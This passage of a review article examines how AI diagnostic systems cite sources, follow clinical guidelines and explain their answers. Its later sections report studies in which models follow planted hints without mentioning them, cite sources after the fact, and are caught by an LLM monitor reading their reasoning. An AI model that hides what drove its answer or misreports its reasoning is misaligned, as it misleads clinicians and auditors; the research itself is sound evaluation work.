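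A reference for a wrong diagnosis can also help a careful reader notice the error. Another patient's list of findings began with focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters, and the correct diagnosis was an inherited form of that condition. DeepRare treated the scarring as one symptom among many and ranked CREST syndrome first. CREST is named after five features, including calcium deposits and poor circulation in the fingers, and the patient's list contained none of them. The cited OMIM entry describes these features, so a physician who compared it with the patient's list would have reason to doubt the diagnosis. Checking only that the entry was about CREST would not reveal the mismatch.

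### Do the cited sources support the claims?

DeepRare's dead-link check only partly tests whether a source is traceable. The specialists also assessed reliability and relevance, but they did not test whether each cited source supported the sentence attached to it. Researchers who have tested this directly report figures much lower than 95.4%.

SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to audit the web sources that language models cite when they answer medical questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that retrieval did not solve the problem.

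The support rate for whole responses looks worse than the rate for single statements because one unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail. If each statement independently had a 90% chance of being supported, a response with seven statements would be fully supported only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Both rates matter to a physician, since an unsupported statement may be a minor detail or the one on which the diagnosis depends.

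In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues measured support for each claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, so the guidelines contained the answers. All fourteen models received the same retrieved sections.

After software checked the wording of the quotations, another model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, judged whether the quotations alone were enough to support each claim. It judged each claim three times, and the majority verdict counted. Two of the researchers independently labeled 70 claims without seeing the model's verdicts. Their chance-corrected agreement with the model was 0.86 and 0.81, about as high as their agreement with each other.

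The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of all their claims. The last column adds claims for which the judge found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Support exists in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
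| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The first five models hardly differ in their ability to quote, but the share of claims that the quotations fully support ranges from 33% to 78%. Style explains part of the difference, since Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and a long sentence needs more evidence. But Claude Opus 5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions to require support for every point in a sentence, most models improved somewhat.

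These were favorable conditions because the answers were known to be in the guidelines. A system searching for a rare disease may find only a few case reports, or nothing that settles the question.

### Correct answers without support

In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that gives the right answer also has support for it. Three models (GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5) read reports of 97 clinical trials, mostly of programs to prevent mental disorders. Their task was to rate each trial's risk of bias, not to make a diagnosis. The rating is a structured judgment about whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its results. Human reviewers had already rated the same trials.

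For each answer a model gave, software retrieved the five passages of the trial report that best matched the question, answer and explanation. GPT-5 then judged whether the passages supported the answer, contradicted it, did not contain the evidence or fell outside the scope of the question, and it had to quote the text on which it based its verdict.

The judge found support for 60% to 65% of answers, depending on the model, but accuracy was much higher. When the ratings were reduced to two categories, GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers on every overall conclusion about a trial, yet the judge found support for only about 63% of those conclusions.

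Liang and colleagues count the remaining answers as hallucinations, which is too strong because the evidence may have been in a part of the report that the software did not retrieve. The share of supported answers rose when the judge saw three passages instead of one, and rose again with five. The software also searched mainly for shared words, so it could miss evidence that was worded differently. The verdicts also depend on the judge. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, it put many more answers outside the scope of the question.

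Even so, the study gives physicians a reason not to assume that a correct diagnosis comes with a sound explanation and sound sources. In this test, the judge often could not find evidence for correct answers. A missing quotation also does not make a diagnosis wrong.

### What an exact quotation guarantees

A quotation that exactly matches its source guarantees that the source exists and contains those words, and it tells the reader where to look. Zhang and colleagues' test was slightly less strict, because the software ignored small differences in formatting and accepted an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. An ellipsis can omit an important condition, although most models rarely used one.

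The quotation may still cover only part of the claim. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not include the starting time. The timing may well be correct, but the reader cannot confirm it from the quotation.

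Additions of this kind made up 347 of the 401 shortfalls in that model's claims. In 40 others, the claim was stronger than the source, for example by changing "should" to "must". Nine applied a statement about one group of patients to a wider group, and five presented an association as a cause. Applying a statement too widely was uncommon but could be serious in diagnosis, because a criterion that works for children may not work for adults. The quoted sentence can seem to support the claim if the restriction to children is in the heading above it.

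Full support does not make a claim correct. Zhang and colleagues note that a guideline may be out of date, and that a claim without full support may still be true. A quotation also cannot show that the system chose the right source or that the patient meets the criteria in it.

For the patient with hypophosphatasia, suppose DeepRare had supported a diagnosis of Sjögren syndrome by quoting a reliable textbook as saying that antinuclear antibodies are common in that disease. The quotation would be exact, the claim would be true, and the patient's record would confirm the positive test. The diagnosis would still be wrong, because the patient's low alkaline phosphatase pointed to hypophosphatasia.

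### Deep-DxSearch: training a model to search

DeepRare's models follow instructions on how to search and what to cite. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, a system whose model is instead trained to search and reason together through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from a score called the reward.

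The model can reason about the case, look up a disease in more than 16,000 guideline-based profiles, find similar patients among about 155,000 records, search more than 27 million biomedical documents, or give its diagnosis. It chooses the order of these actions and can search again if the first results are not useful.

Zheng and colleagues describe the reward as balancing an accurate diagnosis, valid evidence and variety in the paths that the model explores. They also trained a version that was rewarded only for its final answer. The full reward improved accuracy by 13.7% over that version. The comparison is fairly clean because both versions had the same search tools and training settings.

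On common diseases, Deep-DxSearch ranked the correct diagnosis first in 42.2% of cases, compared with 23.0% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o reached 18.8% without access to the same collection of sources and 24.0% with it, so access alone helped only a little. Training had less effect on unfamiliar data. The system's advantage over ordinary retrieval was 29.7% on new cases from the datasets used in training, but 9.7% on cases from other datasets.

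With the system's help, physicians' average accuracy on 150 real cases rose from 45.6% to 69.1%. They also preferred its trail of evidence to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Some or all of the gain could have come from physicians adopting the system's answers without checking the sources.

A better search also doesn't guarantee better support for each claim. Zheng and colleagues judge the search for similar patients by whether any patient it returns has the correct diagnosis, which is a sensible test of the search. They also had language models grade the explanations for correctness, usefulness, consistency, relevance and invented symptoms. None of these measures tests whether a cited article supports the sentence that cites it, so a model could do well on all of them and still cite the wrong article for a claim.

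## Checking the step from evidence to diagnosis

Even when every finding and source in a tree is correct, the evidence may fit another disease better. Giving findings the wrong weight was the most common fault in DeepRare's failures.

A finding favors one disease over another only if it is more common in patients with the first. Suppose 90% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of patients with tuberculosis have a cough. A cough then doesn't help distinguish the two diseases. If 50% of the tuberculosis patients have night sweats but only 10% of the pneumonia patients do, night sweats multiply the odds of tuberculosis relative to pneumonia by five. Both symptoms could appear as evidence in a tuberculosis branch, and the branch would not show the reader that only night sweats help distinguish the diseases.

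### The parts of an argument

In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a way to set out everyday arguments that separates the facts from the reasons for drawing a conclusion from them. *From Answers to Arguments* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to diagnosis. The table shows the paper's version, with an invented example.

| Part | Role in an argument | In diagnosis | Example |
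|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The facts | Findings about the patient | Fasting glucose of 8.1 mmol/L |
| Warrant | Why the facts support the claim | How the disease explains the findings | In diabetes, the body cannot keep glucose down |
| Backing | The authority for the warrant | Guidelines, criteria and other medical knowledge | A guideline that sets the threshold at 7.0 mmol/L |
| Rebuttal | What could defeat the claim | Other possible diagnoses | Steroid treatment can also raise glucose |
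| Qualifier | How certain the claim is | Confidence and missing information | Probable, until a second test confirms it |
| Claim | The conclusion | The final diagnosis | Diabetes |

In the pneumonia and tuberculosis tree, the bottom level contains the data and the middle level is a rough warrant. The tree has no place for backing, a rebuttal or a qualifier.

Zhan and colleagues' system has a place for all six, but they use the backing differently from the table. They instruct the model to fill it with reasons for ruling out the other diagnoses, and the output has no field for a source. The reader gets an explicit argument against each rival diagnosis, which most trees lack, but no cited guideline to check.

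The researchers trained small models to write these arguments in three stages. The models first learned to list the findings and rank the possible diagnoses, then to add the warrant and backing, and finally to add the qualifier and the diagnosis. Another language model graded each part from 1 to 5. The overall score for the argument leaves out the claim and averages the other five parts:

score = 100 × average of (grade − 1) / 4

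Three clinicians also graded arguments for 50 cases. Their average grades for the system were 4.1 for data, 3.7 for rebuttal, 3.9 for warrant, 3.8 for backing and 3.7 for the qualifier, which gives a score of 71. They gave a score of 61 to a version trained further with rewards for correct diagnoses, although the automatic grader rated the two versions about equally.

A good score is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. On 897 published cases, one of the trained models scored 72.8, which corresponds to an average grade of 3.9. The grade for the diagnosis itself averaged only 2.3, where 2 means mostly incorrect and 3 means partially correct. The grader could see the correct diagnosis, so it must have given decent grades to many arguments for wrong diagnoses.

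The qualifier was a better guide to whether a diagnosis was right. In a test with 50 cases and five attempts at each, diagnoses the model labeled high-confidence were right 82% of the time, compared with 44% for medium confidence and 14% for low. A version trained on the same arguments in a single stage was right 35%, 33% and 29% of the time for the same three labels, so its labels were of little use. The better version labeled only 17% of its answers high-confidence.

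### Turning a guideline into yes-or-no criteria

A stricter approach replaces the free-form warrant with rules from a clinical guideline. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, treat each recommendation as a function, Y = f(X). X is a list of facts about the patient, such as age and kidney function, and Y is what the guideline recommends. The function is a decision tree in which each branching point is a criterion that is either true or false, such as "age is at least 65", and each end point is a recommendation. The path for a patient is the sequence of criteria that together lead to the recommendation:

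π(X) = (a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

Two different paths can end in the same recommendation, so a model can give the right answer while applying the wrong criteria. A check against the path can detect this.

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 65-year-old man whose routine blood test finds 22 micrograms per liter of PSA, a protein whose level often rises in prostate cancer. The guideline has a separate rule for levels of 20 or more. In simplified form, the man's path has two criteria: his PSA is raised, and it is at least 20. He meets both, so the path ends in the referral that the guideline prescribes for that level. A reader can check the path by looking up the blood test, finding the cutoff in the guideline and comparing 22 with 20.

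This path justifies sending the man to a specialist but does not show that he has cancer, because an enlarged or inflamed prostate can also raise PSA. Guidelines often give firmer grounds for the next step than for a diagnosis. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, since a man with a PSA of 19.9 would take a different branch even though his risk is almost the same.

### Building and testing the trees

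Deng and colleagues' system, CPGPrompt, uses one language model to convert a guideline into a tree and another to answer the tree's questions about a patient. Some branching points depend on a single feature, such as a sudden, severe headache. Others depend on a count, such as the migraine diagnosis, which requires at least two of three listed features. The software counts the answers, follows the matching branch and logs every question and answer.

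The researchers tested the system on 323 invented patient notes using guidelines for headache, low back pain and suspected prostate cancer. It never missed a patient who needed a referral. But all of the back pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients needed one, so a program that referred everybody would have done almost as well. The system also referred more than two-thirds of the 30 headache patients who did not need a referral. It was much worse at choosing the correct pathway than at deciding whether to refer. Its F1 scores for choosing the pathway, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer.

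In *Radiology Guideline-Derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*, Zhou and Chen (2026) had better results with three imaging guidelines, for kidney cysts, masses near the ovaries, and thyroid nodules. Their software links each criterion to the guideline's definitions of its terms. If a rule applies to lesions that have a certain appearance and are less than 10 cm across, the software splits it into two questions and requires a yes to both.

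When the researchers compared the graphs with the guidelines, they found support for 489 of 490 criteria and 266 of 276 rules (96.4%). This comparison can detect a rule that the software made up or distorted, but not one that it left out.

On 347 cases, a fast model called Jev chose the correct risk category or management plan 57.3% of the time without the graphs and 90.8% with them. GPT-4o did only slightly better with the graphs (82.7%) than with retrieved guideline passages (80.1%). The test also favors the graphs because some reference answers came from applying the same guidelines to the reported findings.

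### Where the rules break

Software can introduce errors when it converts a guideline into a tree. CPGPrompt sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet. A reader following a path through such a tree would find that every answer matched the record, and would have to open the guideline to see that the required number was wrong. Deng and colleagues checked each tree by hand and regenerated the faulty ones before the test, so their results do not show how the system would perform without that work.

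Conditions about time caused trouble both in building the trees and in using them. The back pain guideline distinguishes a first episode that began within the past 12 weeks from pain that began within 12 weeks but has not improved after one to six weeks. A clinician can usually tell from a single note which description fits, but the model sometimes failed to combine the dates and took the wrong branch.

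The system also handled statements about what a patient does not have poorly. Headache notes often contain phrases such as "denies neurological deficits", and the system tended to refer these patients anyway. On headache notes that met none of the guideline's criteria, its F1 score was 0.06. In the radiology test, the main recurring problem was that the model confused similar terms. In 11 thyroid cases, it treated "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as the guideline's "irregular margins", which put the patient in a higher risk category.

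Shen and colleagues found a subtler mistake in one of their own rules, on collecting urine from children. The guideline calls for a catheter if a reliable clean sample is not possible, but their program could recommend both methods at once. The researchers had rerun the programs on all of their stored cases and reproduced every output, but this shows only that the programs are consistent, since a faulty program gives the same wrong answer every time. Converting recommendations into trees also failed in many cases. Of 3,796 recommendations that looked usable, 996 did not produce a tree that passed the automatic checks.

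Some patients do not fit within any single guideline. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented 52-year-old man with chest tightness on exertion and a normal first blood test for heart damage. He also has a sore calf and has just taken a 13-hour flight, which raises the possibility of a blood clot in the lungs. One guideline covers the heart and another covers clots, but following both correctly would not show how likely one condition is relative to the other. The hoarse man with seven diagnoses would need even more guidelines.

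Forcing a case into a tree can make the answer worse. Shen and colleagues adapted CPGPrompt for general medical questions. For each case, they retrieved three guideline recommendations and had a small model build a tree. Average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 53.3% to 40.2%. This shows the danger of applying rules that may not fit the patient, though it did not test the original system, whose trees people had checked.

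### Right answers and right paths

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, measured how often models reach the right decision and how closely their steps follow the guideline. They used GPT-5.2 to extract decision paths from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines and to write a patient case for each path. They then tested sixteen models on 7,458 of these cases, with the guideline provided.

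To compare two paths, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how well each of the tested model's steps matches each reference step. Software then lines up the two sequences in order, allowing one step to match several, and averages the mismatches. If the matched pairs score 1, 1 and 0.4, the deviation is (0 + 0 + 0.6) / 3, or 20%. Each model took the test twice, once with a full description of the case and once having to ask for information one question at a time. In the second version, its questions counted as its path. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

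| Model | Correct decision, full case | Deviation, full case | Correct decision, asking questions | Deviation, asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 67.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4 | 32.4 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8 | 41.2 | 26.6 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1 | 44.6 | 28.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 66.2 | 51.3 | 26.3 | 69.2 |

When given the full case, GPT-5.4 stayed closest to the guideline's path but made fewer correct decisions than the other four models. Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4, but its path was almost twice as far from the guideline's. A reader therefore cannot infer from a correct decision that the model followed the guideline, or from a path that appears to follow the guideline that the decision is correct.

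Every model did much worse when it had to ask questions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision after leaving out some steps, adding unnecessary ones and reversing the order of others.

Some deviations are harmless. The order of questions about fever and cough, for example, may make no difference to the patient. Still, when annotators chose which of two paths was closer to the reference, the measure matched their choice 90% of the time. The cases are artificial, and they are easier than real ones in an important respect, because each was written to fit one path through a guideline that the model already had. The test also predates the strongest current models.

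Shen and colleagues found a smaller gap between correct answers and accepted reasoning in their own model, MedGuideX. Given the relevant guideline, it recommended the right action in 68.3% of 300 cases. Two language models judged whether its written reasoning justified the action, and accepted it in 58.9% and 60.1% of cases. They could accept the reasoning only if the action was also right, so about one in eight correct recommendations came with reasoning they rejected. The researchers also changed one fact about each of 100 patients so that the recommendation should change too. MedGuideX was right both before and after the change for 51 of them.

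### Three automatic checks

Physicians will rarely have time to compare a whole path with a guideline, so several groups have tried to automate the comparison. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) checks each disease that a model proposes against a profile of what a careful clinician should consider before accepting it. The profile lists findings for and against the disease, conditions that resemble it, critical tests and the requirements for settling on the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed the profiles, which language models had extracted from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease.

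VeriDx labels each requirement for a diagnosis as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If a model proposes a blood clot in the lungs, for example, it should address the imaging evidence and other causes of breathlessness. A missing test counts as unresolved, not as a negative result. The system can then have the model add a missing test or rival diagnosis, or hold off on a final answer.

Cao and Chen tested this on 188 real, complex respiratory cases, revealing the information in three stages. With the profiles, GPT-5.5 scored 0.68 out of 1 for revising its diagnoses as results came in, compared with 0.36 without them. Its score for planning tests rose from 0.33 to 0.64, but its score for the final diagnosis rose only from 0.62 to 0.71. Profiles written by specialists were slightly better than the extracted ones. These scores measure how much the checks improve the model's work, not how often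 a "satisfied" label is correct. Language models also extract and judge the claims, so an early misreading can carry through to the end.

Fan and colleagues rely more on formal logic. Their system, VerClin, translates each guideline into conditions that trigger it and conditions that exclude it, then checks these against the facts of the case. It marks each condition as true, false, conflicting or unknown. For the man with the sore calf, the normal heart test cannot count against the flight and the calf pain, because those facts belong to a different guideline.

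VerClin then ranks the guidelines that apply by adding two scores, with the lowest total first. The priority score runs from 0 for critical advice to 3 for low-priority advice, and the match score runs from 0 for a strong match with the case to 2 for a weak match. Critical advice with a weak match totals 2, so it ranks above low-priority advice with a strong match, which totals 3. This ranking draws attention to dangerous possibilities but does not measure how probable they are.

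On HealthBench Professional, a set of questions that clinicians put to AI systems, VerClin scored 74.4, while the same underlying model with five retrieved guideline passages scored 69.9. On a harder set of health conversations, VerClin scored 50.4 against 45.7, and on a third benchmark the two systems tied. These results overstate VerClin's performance, because the researchers took the guidelines from benchmark material and corrected the rules using failures on the same benchmarks. The logic also depends heavily on a language model to interpret unclear conditions, and without this step the score on HealthBench Professional fell by almost nine points. VerClin checks which guidelines apply but not what the model writes afterwards, so the answer can still depart from them.

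*Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check the options in multiple-choice medical questions. A model first writes out its reasoning without choosing an answer. It then decides, for each option separately, whether the reasoning makes it true, makes it false or leaves it unknown. If any option is unknown, the system looks up definitions and synonyms for it in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and judges all of the options again.

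With GPT-5.5, this second round raised the share of questions answered correctly from 82.9% to 92.5%. But it mostly checks whether each option is consistent with the model's own reasoning, so if the model weighed the evidence wrongly, the wrong option could look true. A definition of a disease also doesn't show whether the disease fits the patient better than the other candidates do. As in the test of Tree-of-Reasoning, the right answer was always among the options.

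### When no rule settles the question

Explicit criteria work best when a guideline specifies which result establishes a disease. In DiReCT's diagrams for heart failure, for example, an abnormal ultrasound confirms a suspected diagnosis. A physician can then check the inference almost as easily as a laboratory value. In the hypophosphatasia case, however, two yes-or-no criteria would have recorded the low alkaline phosphatase and the positive antibody test, but not which mattered more.

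Numerical weights could make that judgment explicit, but someone would have to choose them. A rare disease may have too few patients to estimate how often each finding occurs, and findings are seldom independent, so a precise weight could make a guess look like an established rule.

Rewarding a model for following guidelines can also lower its accuracy. Shen and colleagues gave MedGuideX an additional reward during training when its reasoning agreed with the most relevant guideline recommendation they could find. Its average accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 58.9% without the reward, and it was lower on all four benchmarks. The recommendation may not always have suited the question, a problem that any automatic system for choosing guidelines will face.

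A diagnostic tree could use rules for the steps that guidelines settle and mark the others as matters of judgment. For the judgment steps, naming the closest competing diagnosis and a test that would distinguish it from the proposed one would be more useful than adding another supporting citation.

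## Whether the displayed path is how the model reached its answer

A tree can have genuine findings, sound sources and a reasonable inference, and still be a justification that the model composed after choosing the diagnosis. DeepRare works in this order. Its main model first settles the ranked list of diseases, D, using its earlier candidates, the patient's information (I) and the system's memory (M). It then receives that list and writes the linked rationale, R. In a simplified version of the notation that Zhao and colleagues use:

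D = model(earlier candidates, I, M)

(D, R) = model(D, I, M)

The list is an input to the second step, so the rationale can't have influenced it. Similarly, an article that DeepRare finds only when it looks up a candidate disease may have affected whether the model kept that disease, but it can't be why the model first proposed it.

A rationale written after an answer can still accurately describe how the answer was reached. For example, a physician who recognizes a disease at a glance can often name the feature they recognized it by. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's rationale is faithful in this sense. Some papers use the word differently. In DiReCT it means agreement with physicians' reasoning, and in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) it means that the cited source supports the claim. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a reasoning graph purely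 as output and makes no claim about the model's hidden process.

### Planted hints

One way to test an explanation is to add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation does not mention the hint, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can omit a factor that drove its answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, disclose hints they were given. The disclosure rate was often below 20%, according to Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*.

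Models also follow hints in medical questions without mentioning them in their explanations. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, while the other two models' almost never did. The researchers detected mentions by searching for set wording, so they may have missed subtler ones.

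Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 medical questions and two kinds of misleading sentence. One kind was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and the other simply said that the wrong answer was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether each model's visible response mentioned the misleading sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer after an invented claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the claim | Response omitted the assertion |
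|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion changed more answers, and the model mentioned it in fewer responses. In responses that didn't mention the assertion, the model chose the asserted answer 61% to 88% of the time.

The first two models in the table also make their full reasoning available, and it omitted the misleading sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full reasoning. A diagnostic tree is part of the visible response, so the higher omission rates for visible responses probably better indicate how often a tree would omit such a sentence.

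These artificial tests add one sentence to the end of a multiple-choice question. But Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that something similar happens in hospital records when clinicians copy a wrong diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history. The assertion's apparent source also matters. GPT-5.4 chose the asserted answer 71 percentage points more often than usual when the assertion seemed to come from an authority, but only 4 points more often when it seemed to come from the patient.

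A hint can influence a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such chains of reasoning from the smallest model, cut each one off at various points, and had the model continue from there on a copy of the question without the hint. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model still reached the hinted answer. The written steps did affect the answer, but a reader could not have seen from those steps that a hint had influenced them.

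### Deleted findings

Another test is to remove a finding that the explanation cites and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the finding may not have mattered.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, describe a test case about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what doctors are most likely to find next, GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can also cause the baby's other problems. The model cited five concepts, and the researchers removed them one at a time.

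| Concept removed | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Same |
| Heart defect | Changed to a sign of a blocked intestine |
| Mother's substance use | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Bolla and colleagues score this explanation 0.60 because three of the five removals changed the answer. However, the last two concepts are the model's own conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what text the researchers removed for those two.

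The unchanged answers are hard to interpret too. The heart defect may have been enough by itself, in which case the model could have used the jaw and palate findings without needing them. Similarly, deleting the suspicious scan from the breast cancer patient's record would probably not change her diagnosis, because the biopsy result would remain.

Across six models and 150 exam questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Some of these changes may have been chance, since the models also changed their answers in about 12% of repeated runs on the original questions. The average score was higher for wrong answers (0.398) than for right ones (0.212). Bolla and colleagues suggest that correct answers can come from shortcuts that the model later justifies in plausible clinical language. A simpler explanation is that models are less certain of their wrong answers, so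 any change to the question is more likely to alter them.

Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the part of the question behind every reasoning step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points, although they write that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them. That claim compares the share of a model's few wrong answers that improved with the share of its many right answers that got worse.

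*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a finer measure, comparing how much each concept affects the answer with how much the explanations imply it does. On medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match, and the other models scored lower. These scores are very uncertain (the range for GPT-3.5 was 0.18 to 0.77), and the models are now old.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

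A source can support a statement even if the model never used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document that agrees. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) The citation is correct but not faithful, because the document had no effect on the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

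To look for it, they took a short phrase from a model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase. Then they asked the question again. Command R+, a model designed for retrieval, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when they had chosen it at random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

The test shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a document, which is indirect evidence about how it chose its original sources. It does not show that 57% of ordinary citations are post-rationalized, and it had no comparison with unaltered documents.

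*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added that comparison and used a smaller model. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the citation moved to the cartoon. Citations moved in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages.

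The comparison also revealed a flaw in one version of the test, which added the phrase to documents that the model had already cited for something else. The model cited all of these documents before the change and 79% to 90% of them after it, so the high rate afterward doesn't show that the phrase led the model to cite them.

Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search systems trained this way from the same base model, and their faithfulness rates were within about four percentage points of the base model's. *MedAgent-R1* reports a related problem in a medical model trained only on final answers. The model kept the citation format but filled in claims from memory, and 31.8% of its claims had no citation or one that did not support them.

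*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses a more direct method, examining which internal components of a small Llama model control whether it adds a citation. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial system would rarely have.

### Does faithfulness matter to a clinician?

A physician who only wants to confirm a fact can use a correct source even if the model didn't use it. Fok and Weld, who consider verifiability most important for a single decision, point out that people often solve a problem by intuition and justify the answer afterwards, and that the justification can still help someone else check it. But a faithful explanation can be useless for checking an answer. For example, the numerical weights of a large statistical model may give some insight into how it made a prediction, but nobody could check the prediction by reading them.

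This argument is strongest when the clinician can settle the question. Once the vitamin C test had confirmed scurvy, it no longer mattered how the system had reached that diagnosis. But physicians often have to act while a diagnosis is uncertain, and then they rely partly on the system's judgment, so faithfulness can matter even for one decision. Suppose a referral letter names tuberculosis and the model adopts that diagnosis, but the tree lists only the cough, the fever and the scan. A physician who has read the letter may think that two independent opinions agree, when the model only copied the letter.

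Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's abilities over time. A clinician who uses the same system every week needs to know when to distrust it. If its mistakes come from copying earlier diagnoses but its trees always cite the scans, the clinician will learn to double-check the scans and will be unprepared for the next mistake.

They also accept that explanations can be useful for finding faults in a system and auditing it. Developers and hospital safety teams do most of this work, though clinicians take part when they review a missed diagnosis. An unfaithful explanation can mislead such a review. The specialists who classified DeepRare's failures worked from its output, and often blamed wrongly weighted findings, such as the antinuclear antibodies in the hypophosphatasia case. If a similar past case or another program's suggestion had led to the wrong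 diagnosis instead, correcting the weights would not fix the error. Deleting the antibody result and running the case again would be a simple way to check whether it affected the diagnosis.

Auditors would also do better with the model's full reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad used another language model as a monitor to detect answers that a misleading sentence had changed. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 78% of these answers when it read the full reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, but at most 32% when it read only a model's visible response. The 78% is probably an overestimate because the researchers used the same data to write the monitor's instructions.

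### What a tree format changes

In Tree-of-Reasoning, the model names each disease before it lists the evidence. Reversing the order would let the written evidence affect the choice, though the experiments with hints show that reasoning written before an answer can omit what influenced it. The ablation by Peng and colleagues shows that the format affects the answers, but it does not show that the findings in a particular branch led to the diagnosis above them.

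Some systems calculate the answer from the structure they display. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), a language model writes arguments for and against a claim, each argument has a numerical strength, and a fixed procedure combines them into a verdict. Changing a strength or adding an argument changes the result. The arguments therefore show how the verdict was calculated, but not why the model wrote them. The system checks factual claims rather than diagnoses, but *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) applies a similar approach to decision support. CPGPrompt's log also shows the path that produced the answer, because software follows the branches of the guideline, but it does not show why the model answered yes or no at each one.

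No one seems to have directly tested whether a diagnostic evidence tree shows how the model reached its answer. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system picks out findings relevant to a proposed diagnosis, edits them, for example by negating or removing one, and measures how the model's probability for the diagnosis changes. With a small Llama model, the probability fell in 78.8% to 89.5% of cases, depending on the dataset.

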